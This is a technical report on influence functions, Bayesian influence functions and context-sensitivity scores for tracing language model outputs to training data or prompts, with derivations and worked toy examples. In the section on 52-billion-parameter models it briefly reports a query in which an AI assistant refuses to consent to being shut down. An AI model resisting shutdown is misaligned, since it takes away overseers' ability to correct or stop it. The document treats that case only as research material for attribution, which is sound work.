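# Bayesian influence functions and context-sensitivity scores for attributing language model outputs to inputs

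## What it means to trace an output to its inputs

Attribution means assigning credit for a model's output to its inputs. For a language model, these are the training text and the prompt. Influence functions score the training text by estimating how the model's behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. The Bayesian version makes this estimate using many settings of the model's parameters close to the trained ones. Context-sensitivity scores measure how much the probability of an output changes when part of the prompt changes and the parameters stay fixed.

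Scores on prompts take much less compute than scores on training data, so it would be useful if they could substitute for them. Under certain assumptions, they can do so for an idealised predictor. It is less clear whether real language models come close enough to meeting those assumptions, and the question makes little sense until it is clear what each score measures.

The word "attribution" can be confusing because it has two uses, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a statement, as a citation does. Contributive attribution finds a source that led the model to produce the statement, whether or not the source supports it. If a model misinterprets a paragraph and outputs something false, the paragraph contributed to the output but does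 not corroborate it. Influence functions and context-sensitivity scores both aim to identify contributive sources.

### A function of context and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, called the context $c$, it computes a probability $p_w(t \mid c)$ for every token $t$ that could come next. This computation, called a forward pass, also depends on the model's weights $w$, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. To generate a response, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from this product to define attribution to context.

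The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Suppose that after "The capital of Poland is", a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.80 and "London" 0.01. The loss on "Warsaw" is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$, and the loss on "London" is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$. A token with a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and there is no upper limit.

The losses of successive tokens add up because logarithms turn products into sums. If a full stop then follows "Warsaw" with probability 0.50, the two tokens together have probability 0.40 and loss $0.22 + 0.69 \approx 0.92$ (the parts are rounded). *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sum, while *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) divides it by the number of tokens, which would give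 0.46 here. Summing can give a long document a large score merely because it is long.

Training adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the training examples. After training, those examples affect the output only through the weights. The context enters the forward pass directly and does not change the weights.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers use the same tools for both routes, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The paper adds attribution to internal components of the model, such as single neurons, as a third branch, and argues that the branches differ mainly in perspective. These similarities are a good reason to compare the scores, but not yet to expect them to agree, since the same tool can measure something quite different when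 applied to a different input.

### One wrong answer, two questions

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tests models on prompts that falsely state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. It uses about 63,000 prompts of this form, pairing each country with other countries' capitals. The models sometimes output the capital they memorised in training and sometimes the one in the prompt.

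If the output is "London", one can ask which words in the prompt led to it, and test the answer by deleting the false sentence and running the same model again. One can also ask which training data led to it, and test the answer by removing some documents from the training corpus, training a new model on the rest, and giving the new model the original prompt. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two tests might come out. Each cell gives the probability of "London", with the loss in brackets.

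| | False sentence and question | Question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full training corpus | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.01 (4.61) |
| Corpus without the texts on Warsaw | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.10 (2.30) |

In the model trained on everything, deleting the false sentence from the prompt raises the loss on "London" by 4.1. Keeping that sentence but removing the Warsaw texts from training lowers the loss by 0.4. The sentence therefore made "London" much more likely and the Warsaw texts made it slightly less likely, and neither number can be calculated from the other. The two effects also depend on each other. In the model trained without the Warsaw texts, deleting the false sentence raises the loss by only 2.2, because "London" was more likely even without that sentence. A full account of the influence of training would also have to include texts unrelated to Poland, from which the model learned its tendency to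 repeat what a prompt states.

Some evidence suggests that training data matters even when the prompt contains an answer. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city occurs in the Pile, the training corpus for one of their model families, and found that models gave the memorised capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. This is a correlation across countries, and nobody tested it by retraining a model with fewer mentions of a given country. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models, using a general word-frequency list instead of corpus counts. They found a clear frequency effect in 17 models and essentially none in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They also found that changing only the wording of the question could move the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The output therefore depends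 on more of the prompt than the false sentence, and the phrasing around that sentence may determine how much effect it has.

The training-side test is possible for small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) separate the training examples that carry some property, such as the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, from the rest of the corpus. They train one model on the whole corpus and another without those examples. If only the first model ranks the correct statement above all the false alternatives, they take the removed examples to be where it learned the fact. They note that this is an idealisation, because a model may also learn a property from related text, in which case no removable set of examples isolates it completely.

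The two questions are hardest to separate when the prompt matches what the model learned in training. If the false sentence is replaced with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the output will probably be "Warsaw" with or without it, so a deletion test gives the sentence a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend this result, since they hold that no part of the context should get credit for a statement that comes from training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, see it as a problem, because a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. Reading the output does not resolve this either, because a model can produce identical text by copying from the prompt or by recalling from its weights, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) observes.

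### Two senses of frozen weights

Testing every training example by retraining would take one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. Most methods therefore estimate the effect of training data from a finished checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights, without retraining. This is one meaning of "frozen weights".

The restriction alters the question. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three levels of access: to the training algorithm, to checkpoints saved along the way, and to the final model only. Someone who can rerun the algorithm can ask how much an example contributed to the model. Someone who holds only the final model cannot go back in time, and Wei and colleagues propose asking instead how sensitive the model is to the example. Their gold standard is to continue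 training from the checkpoint on the full data, continue again from the same checkpoint with the example left out, and subtract:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g(w^* + \Delta w_{\text{without } i}) - g(w^* + \Delta w_{\text{all}})\,\big]$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights from the extra training, and $g$ is the output of interest. The subtraction is necessary because developers usually stop training before the model has converged, so further training changes the model even when no example is left out. The expectation averages over random factors such as the order of the examples. This procedure serves as a benchmark for methods that use less compute and don't train the model further.

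An example's contribution to a model can differ from the model's sensitivity to it. An example might have had a decisive effect early in training but no effect on how the finished model responds to it now. Authors differ on which of the two they claim to estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the target as how the model would change if a given sequence were added to its training set. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) defines influence more modestly, as a response to giving a sentence more weight rather than a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it. The more modest definition seems the safer default for scores computed from a single checkpoint.

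Work on prompts uses "frozen weights" more literally. Every forward pass uses the same $w$ and only the context varies, so one can run the counterfactual directly. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, for a prompt of $n$ tokens, $n$ runs of the model give the exact effect of leaving out each token in turn. For long prompts, even this takes so much compute that they look for a shortcut.

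The meaning of "leaving out" an input remains unsettled. The obvious way to vary a training example is to scale its share of each training step up or down, but Liaw and colleagues report no consensus on the equivalent for a piece of context. Their own method gradually masks the model's attention to a token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens outright and mention a placeholder as another option. These interventions may not produce the same ranking, even on the same prompt.

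In this report, "context-sensitivity score" refers to a family of measures. Each one holds the model's weights fixed, changes part of the context and records how much the probability of an output changes. The measures differ in how they change the context, which output they track and how they combine the results of many changes into one score.

### Importance weights, observables and posteriors

The dial on a training example has a standard notation. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$ and give each example an importance weight $\beta_i$. The total training loss becomes

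$$L_\beta(w) = \sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(w).$$

In ordinary training, every $\beta_i$ equals 1. Setting $\beta_i = 0$ removes example $i$, and setting $\beta_i = 2$ counts it twice. An observable $\phi(w)$ is any number computed from the model's weights $w$, and we want to explain how it changes. The influence of example $i$ on $\phi$ is the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\beta_i$ moves away from 1. This rate describes only very small changes in $\beta_i$, so using it to predict the effect of removing the example assumes that the rate stays the same down to $\beta_i = 0$.

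An attribution depends on the choice of observable. In the wrong-capital example, the observable could be the loss on "London", $\phi(w) = -\ln p_w(\text{London} \mid c)$, or the difference between the losses on "London" and "Warsaw". Sindlinger and colleagues use a difference of this kind because an example that makes all city names more likely would affect both losses, and the effect would cancel out. The context $c$ is part of the observable's definition, so a context score compares different observables at fixed weights, whereas a training-data score measures how one observable changes with the weights. We would therefore need an argument to expect the two scores to agree.

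The difficult part is working out how the weights respond to a change in $\beta_i$. The classical approach tracks how the single best setting $w^*$ shifts, which requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Bayesian approach considers many settings at once, using a posterior. This is a probability distribution over weights that combines a prior, which states how plausible each setting was before any data, with how well the setting predicts the data. Kreer and colleagues make the posterior probability of $w$ proportional to $e^{-L_\beta(w)}$ times the prior, so if two settings have equal priors, the one whose total loss is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. They then replace the prior with a bell curve centred on $w^*$, which gives a local posterior, a distribution over settings that have low loss and lie close to the trained weights. The local posterior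 is used to study the checkpoint, and developers don't train models by sampling from it.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together and low together. For example, a posterior might have only four equally probable settings of the weights. Across the four, the loss on a training example is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the loss on a query is 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6. The averages are 0.5 and 1.3. Multiplying the two deviations from average in each setting and averaging the products gives a covariance of 0.055. It is positive because the settings that fit the training example well also fit the query well.

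Raising the example's importance weight makes those settings more probable, so the average loss on the query falls at a rate of 0.055 per unit of weight. The Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance, here −0.055. Extrapolating to a weight of zero, which removes the example entirely, gives a predicted average query loss of 1.355, up from 1.300. Recomputing the four probabilities by hand gives 1.354. This check can't be done by hand for a model with billions of parameters and real text, and the prediction may be much less accurate there.

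## Classical influence functions and where they fail

The classical influence function calculates how the single best setting of a model's weights changes when one training example counts slightly more. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to find observations with an outsized effect on a fitted model, mostly with small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which mentions an early study with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

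### Deriving the formula

Let $w^*(\beta)$ be the weights that minimise the total loss $L_\beta$ for a given set of importance weights. The derivation assumes that this minimum is unique and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. At the minimum the loss is flat, so its gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero:

$$\sum_j \beta_j \nabla \ell_j(w^*(\beta)) = 0$$

This condition holds for every $\beta$ close to 1, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as $\beta_i$ changes. Raising $\beta_i$ adds to it directly, at the rate $\nabla \ell_i$. It also moves the weights, which changes all the gradients at a rate given by the Hessian $H$ times the movement. The two changes have to cancel:

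$$H\,\frac{dw^*}{d\beta_i} + \nabla \ell_i(w^*) = 0$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that the derivative exists if $H$ has an inverse. Solving for it and applying the chain rule to the observable $\phi$ gives the influence of example $i$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\beta_i} = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on a query, a negative influence means that giving the example more weight improves the model's performance on the query. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points to changes in the weights. Where the training loss curves steeply, the weights move little, and where it is nearly flat, the weights can move a long way. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising another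 7, although many were harmful.

### Three points and one weight

Consider a model with a single weight $w$ and the training data 0, 1 and 5. The loss on a point $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$, with gradient $w-x$ and second derivative 1. The total training loss is minimized at $w=2$, where the three gradients sum to zero, and its Hessian is 3. The query loss is $(w-4)^2/2$, which equals 2 at $w=2$.

At $w=2$ the query loss has gradient $-2$ and the loss on the point 5 has gradient $-3$. The influence of that point is therefore

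$$-(-2)\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-3) = -2.$$

Removing the point lowers its importance weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated rise in query loss is 2. Refitting the model to 0 and 1 alone gives $w=0.5$ and a query loss of 6.125. The actual rise is 4.125, more than twice the estimate.

The gap arises because the influence is the slope at $\beta=1$, and the estimate extends that slope linearly to $\beta=0$. The exact optimum is $w^*(\beta) = (1+5\beta)/(2+\beta)$. Its slope is 1 when the point has full weight and 2.25 when the point has none, because removing the point also removes its contribution to the Hessian. The linear estimate therefore gives $w=1$ at $\beta=0$ instead of the exact $w=0.5$, which accounts for 1.625 of the missing 2.125. The other 0.5 comes from linearizing the query loss.

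In a large dataset this error can be tiny. With a thousand copies of each point, the predicted rise from removing a single 5 is 0.002000, and the actual rise after refitting is 0.002001. The error grows if we remove many examples at once. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) saw the error increase sharply in a small image classifier as they removed a larger percentage of the training data.

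Papers use different conventions, which can make their scores look incompatible. Koh and Liang average the training losses instead of adding them. In the example, this makes the Hessian $1$ and the influence $-6$, but removing a training point now means changing its weight by $-1/3$, so the predicted rise is still $2$. Bae and colleagues measure the effect of lowering a training point's weight, which reverses the sign.

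### Flat directions and unfinished training

The formula works well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where the loss has a unique minimum that training can reach. A neural network's loss usually has no unique minimum, and training usually doesn't reach a minimum at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly on neural networks in practice.

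Classical influence functions can fail because many settings of a large network's weights can fit the data equally well. Suppose we replace $w$ in the example with the sum of two weights, $u+v$. Every pair that sums to 2 is now optimal, so the loss is flat in the direction that raises $u$ and lowers $v$ by the same amount. The curvature in that direction is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, and because it is zero, the Hessian has no inverse. Nearly flat directions cause a milder problem. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so a small error in the estimated curvature can dominate the score.

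Unfinished training causes another difficulty. Suppose training in the example stops at $w=1.5$. Continuing with all three points would lower the query loss by 1.125. Continuing without the point 5 would raise it by 3.0 relative to the stopped model, but this change combines the effect of removal (4.125) with the effect of longer training ($-1.125$). Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the formula predicts that giving an example more weight moves the parameters so that its loss increases, whereas training would reduce that loss.

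The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so that $H$ becomes $H+\lambda I$. A direction with curvature $h$ then contributes $1/(h+\lambda)$ to the score instead of $1/h$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this barely changes a direction with curvature 3, but it cuts the factor of 1,000 above to about 10. In the version with $u$ and $v$, damping makes the influence computable again. It equals $-12/(6+\lambda)$, which approaches the original $-2$ as $\lambda$ shrinks. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ on a small image network that had not converged, and their estimates still correlated at 0.86 with the results of further training without each point.

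### What a damped score measures

Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$ to the training loss, so the score describes how the weights respond to a change in the data under a penalty for moving away from their current values, $w^*$.

A small $\lambda$ won't fix a large negative eigenvalue, so most recent methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

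$$G = \sum_j J_j^\top H_j J_j$$

Here $J_j$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $j$ with respect to the weights, and $H_j$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights. The standard language-model loss is convex in the outputs (before they are converted into probabilities), so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues and $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for any $\lambda>0$.

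This looks like one approximation on top of another. Bae and colleagues found, however, that there is a problem for which the resulting score is the right answer. Let $w^s$ be the final weights, whether or not training has converged, and consider minimising

$$\sum_j D_j(w, w^s) + (\beta_i-1)\,\ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^s\|^2.$$

The term $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Here the convex function is the loss on example $j$ in terms of the network's outputs, and the tangent touches it at the final model's outputs. For a language model, $D_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalises departures from the final model's predictions, regardless of which token was correct.

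The final weights are already optimal for this objective when $\beta_i=1$. In the example stopped at $w=1.5$, the new objective is equivalent to replacing each of the data points 0, 1 and 5 with the model's own prediction, 1.5. Longer training then has no effect by itself, so any movement must come from the changed weight on the point 5.

The proximal Bregman response function gives the minimiser of this objective for each $\beta_i$, and its derivative at $\beta_i=1$ is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The damped Gauss–Newton score is therefore exact, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasises, but it measures influence on this minimiser rather than on the retrained model. It describes a local change from the final weights, in which the model adjusts to one example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. The Bregman objective prevents the effect of longer training, whereas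 Wei and colleagues' benchmark subtracts it afterwards.

Bae and colleagues trained a range of small models, deleted one random example at a time, and divided the gap between the retraining result and the influence estimate into five parts. Two parts are approximation errors, from the linear approximation and from solving the matrix equation inexactly. The other three arise because the influence estimate approximates a different problem from retraining: they come from starting at the final weights instead of from scratch, the damping penalty, and unfinished training. Together, these three accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tested. In a two-layer transformer language model, unfinished training contributed the most.

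On handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response across five networks, but far more weakly with retraining. Rankings agreed less well. One network with a correlation of 0.93 had a rank correlation of only 0.52, so a few large values may have produced much of the match. Increasing the damping $\lambda$ reduced both kinds of error but took the constrained problem further from ordinary retraining.

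This may only redefine success for influence functions, but Bae and colleagues argue that many applications do not require predicting the results of retraining. Finding mislabelled data is one example. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then checked the emails in order of each email's influence on its own loss. This repaired the dataset faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

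The reply is weaker for explaining where a model's behaviour came from. Leaving out some text early in training might have given the network a different internal structure, and a calculation that holds the network's predictions almost fixed cannot represent that. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits. They also leave open how well the proximal Bregman response captures the aspects of training they care about. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses the same interpretation for its modest definition of influence.

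### Making the matrix manageable

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ each have $10^{18}$ entries, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. But the score requires only the product of the inverse with one vector. A researcher can compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once per query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

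Iterative solvers find this product without forming the matrix. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, builds up the inverse through repeated multiplication. For example, it can approximate 1/3 by starting with $r=1$ and repeatedly replacing $r$ with $1+0.4r$, where $0.4=1-0.2\times3$. The estimate at each step is $0.2r$, which gives 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, approaching 1/3. In a neural network, each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, a good answer often needs thousands of steps, and the process starts again for every new query.

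Grosse and colleagues avoided this repetition with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which fits a simplified version of $G$ once and reuses it for all queries. It first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries, which is still too many.

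The next step uses the structure of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. If $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent, the block factors into two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so computing it only requires inverting two matrices with a million entries each. The steps so far make up K-FAC, an older method from optimisation research.

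Independence is a strong assumption, and EK-FAC partly corrects for it. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ as directions but replaces the curvature that the factorisation assigns to each one with the average squared gradient along it, measured on data. Damping then just adds $\lambda$ to each measured value. The correction also helps with a problem specific to transformers, where a weight's gradient is a sum over many related tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures with the full sums. The correction may not be worth its extra pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement in attribution from it and used plain K-FAC.

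### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the observable was the log-probability of the completion. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average measured curvature.

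Once the inverse was manageable, computing the gradients of the training examples became the bottleneck. Doing this for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as the original training. For some queries, the researchers scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which biases the search towards superficial matches. For others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and compressed the query vectors so that they could reuse each training gradient for many queries.

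The accuracy test used the 810-million-parameter model and five queries, with the proximal Bregman response as the reference. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in much less time, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. The test supports using these methods to approximate the proximal Bregman response. It doesn't show how a retrained model would behave, because retraining required too much compute to attempt.

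The results suggested that the models had not simply recited a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence had an influence above 1, and most were far below it. At an influence of 1, adding one copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7.

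The most influential training sequences also changed with model size. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer named Hal and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. But the scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and reversing them reduced the influence to almost nothing.

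These results concern pretrained models taken from a 2022 paper, not the fine-tuned assistants that produced many of the queries. The pretrained models were far smaller than the leading models of 2023. The researchers also held the attention weights fixed and considered only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) examined this shortcut in a model with about 1.6 million such weights. Leaving out attention, a quarter of the weights analysed, lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this loss as acceptable, but it could change which documents rank highest.

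### Differentiating through the training steps

All the methods above start from the trained model and rely on a minimum, real or constructed. The Bayesian influence function also starts from the trained model, but it uses a covariance over nearby weights to avoid inverting a matrix. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the training steps that produced the weights.

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the weights by $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla L_\beta(w_t)$. Let $s_t$ be the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $\beta_i$. It starts at zero, because the initial weights do not depend on the data, and differentiating the update at $\beta=1$ gives

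$$s_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,s_t - \eta\nabla\ell_i(w_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term is the direct push from example $i$ at that step, and the first term carries earlier pushes forward. The calculation needs no inverse and no minimum.

In the three-point example with $\eta=0.1$ and a starting weight of $w=0$, the weight after three steps is 1.31 and its derivative with respect to the importance of the point 5 is 0.95. The influence on the query loss is then $-2.55$, which is exact if training stops there. With more steps, the weight approaches 2, the derivative approaches 1 and the influence approaches the classical $-2$.

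*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves the general version of this convergence for gradient descent, provided that the steps are small enough and the Hessian at the solution is positive definite. The terms of the derivative form the same kind of series that LiSSA sums. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies cases in which the derivative gets further from its limit before it gets closer. In the example too, the derivative is 0.03 away from its limit after four steps and 0.08 away after six, although the weight gets closer to its optimum throughout. The gap is an error for someone who wants the derivative at the solution, but it may be an advantage for attribution, since a model whose training stopped early has a different sensitivity to its data from one that converged.

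The method requires a record of the training run, including the order of the examples and the weights along the way, so it can't be used with only the final checkpoint. It is also still a first-order estimate, so it keeps the error that comes from extending a slope to a full removal. Sindlinger and colleagues note that two recent methods of this kind, SOURCE and MAGIC, may match the leave-one-out effect more closely. They left both out of their comparison because the methods don't scale well to large numbers of queries.

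## The Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian influence function measures how an average over a posterior changes. That rate of change is a covariance, so the method needs neither a well-behaved minimum nor an inverse Hessian.

### Differentiating an average

Let $\pi(w)$ be the prior. With importance weights $\beta$, the posterior average of an observable $\phi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi(w)\, e^{-L_\beta(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-L_\beta(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}.$$

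The weight $\beta_i$ appears only in the exponents, where it multiplies the loss $\ell_i(w)$. Differentiating $e^{-L_\beta}$ with respect to $\beta_i$ therefore brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$. Relative to the denominator, the numerator changes at the rate $-\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]$ and the denominator at the rate $-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. The quotient rule combines them:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\beta[\phi]}{\partial \beta_i}\bigg|_{\beta=1} = -\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$$

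The only step that needs care is moving the derivative inside the integral. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) justify it under the mild condition that, as the importance weights vary around 1, the reweighted density stays below some function with a finite integral.

The formula is exact and contains no gradients. It gives an example's influence on its own loss as the negative of a variance, so giving the example more weight never raises its average loss. The classical formula can wrongly predict an increase when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

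### From Bayesian robustness to neural networks

The identity is much older than its use on neural networks. Giordano and colleagues credit versions of it to a 1986 paper by Diaconis and Freedman and to several later papers on Bayesian robustness, the study of how much a Bayesian conclusion depends on the choice of prior and model. Those papers used covariances to find derivatives. Giordano and colleagues instead differentiated averages to get better covariances, because their fast approximation to the posterior gives good averages but poor covariances.

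Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, applied the identity to the weight of each observation to estimate how much a posterior average would change if the data had been a different random sample. One example is how much a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election would have changed if the pollsters had happened to reach other people. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recomputes the posterior each time. Their method computes all the covariances from one set of posterior samples. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends it to clustered data.

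Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, puts the covariances between the log-likelihoods of all pairs of observations into one matrix, $W$. These equal the covariances of the losses because the two minus signs cancel. Bayesian influence is the negative of the loss covariance, so the matrix of influences among training examples is $-W$. It is symmetric, so example A affects the loss on B as much as B affects the loss on A. Iba shows that the leading eigenvectors of $W$ can capture most of its structure when the remaining eigenvalues are small.

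These statisticians worked with models whose posteriors they could sample. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, and a developer usually wants to explain one particular checkpoint anyway, not every network that would fit the data. Kreer and colleagues therefore average over the local posterior around the checkpoint $w^*$, which has the density

$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

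The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights close to $w^*$. The local Bayesian influence is again minus the covariance, now taken over $p_\gamma$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced this localisation in *The Local Learning Coefficient* because they needed to keep samples near a minimum to measure how much room the weights have to move without raising the loss.

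### The three points again

In the earlier example with one weight and the data 0, 1 and 5, a flat prior gives a normal posterior with mean 2 and variance 1/3. Write $w = 2+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the deviation from the mean. The two losses are then

$$\ell_5 = 4.5 - 3\delta + \tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad \phi = 2 - 2\delta + \tfrac12\delta^2.$$

The linear terms contribute $(-3)(-2)\times\tfrac13 = 2$ to the covariance. The quadratic terms contribute $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(\delta^2) = \tfrac14\times\tfrac29 = \tfrac1{18}$, and the cross terms are zero because the normal distribution is symmetric. The Bayesian influence is therefore $-2.056$, compared with the classical $-2$.

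The extra $-0.056$ comes from curvature. Because the query loss curves upward, its average over the posterior is 2.167, higher than its value of 2 at the posterior mean. Upweighting the point 5 moves the mean towards the query, which the classical formula also captures, but it also narrows the posterior, which shrinks the gap between the average loss and the loss at the mean.

Like the classical score, the Bayesian score is a slope, so it can be inaccurate when a point is removed completely. Deleting the point 5 raises the average query loss by 4.21, about twice the predicted 2.06. Iba also gives a formula for the second derivative. It is the average product of three deviations from the mean, one for the observable and one for each of the two data points being reweighted (here the same point twice). Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 3.24, which closes a little over half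 of the gap.

Now let the observable be $w$ itself. It has no curvature, so the Bayesian and classical influences are both exactly 1. Adding a localising term of strength 3, centred on $w=2$, reduces the posterior variance from 1/3 to 1/6 and the influence from 1 to 0.5. Damping the classical formula with $\lambda=3$ also reduces the influence to $3/(3+3)=0.5$.

### When the two functions agree

This agreement is general to first order. Kreer and colleagues approximate the local posterior by a normal distribution with covariance matrix $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$ and expand both losses around $w^*$. The leading term is

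$$-\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top (H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(w^*),$$

which is the damped classical influence with $\gamma$ as the damping. The next term is $-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H_\phi\,\Sigma\,H_i\,\Sigma)$, where $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of the observable and the example's loss, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. In the three-point example, this is the extra $-1/18$. When the training loss is not exactly quadratic, the posterior is also skewed, and the skew adds corrections of a similar size that a normal approximation leaves out.

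The corrections shrink as the dataset grows, because $H$ is a sum over examples, so it grows too and the posterior narrows. With a thousand copies of each of the three points, the curvature term falls from 2.7% of the influence to about 0.003%. The localising term also matters less, since $\gamma$ stays fixed while $H$ grows.

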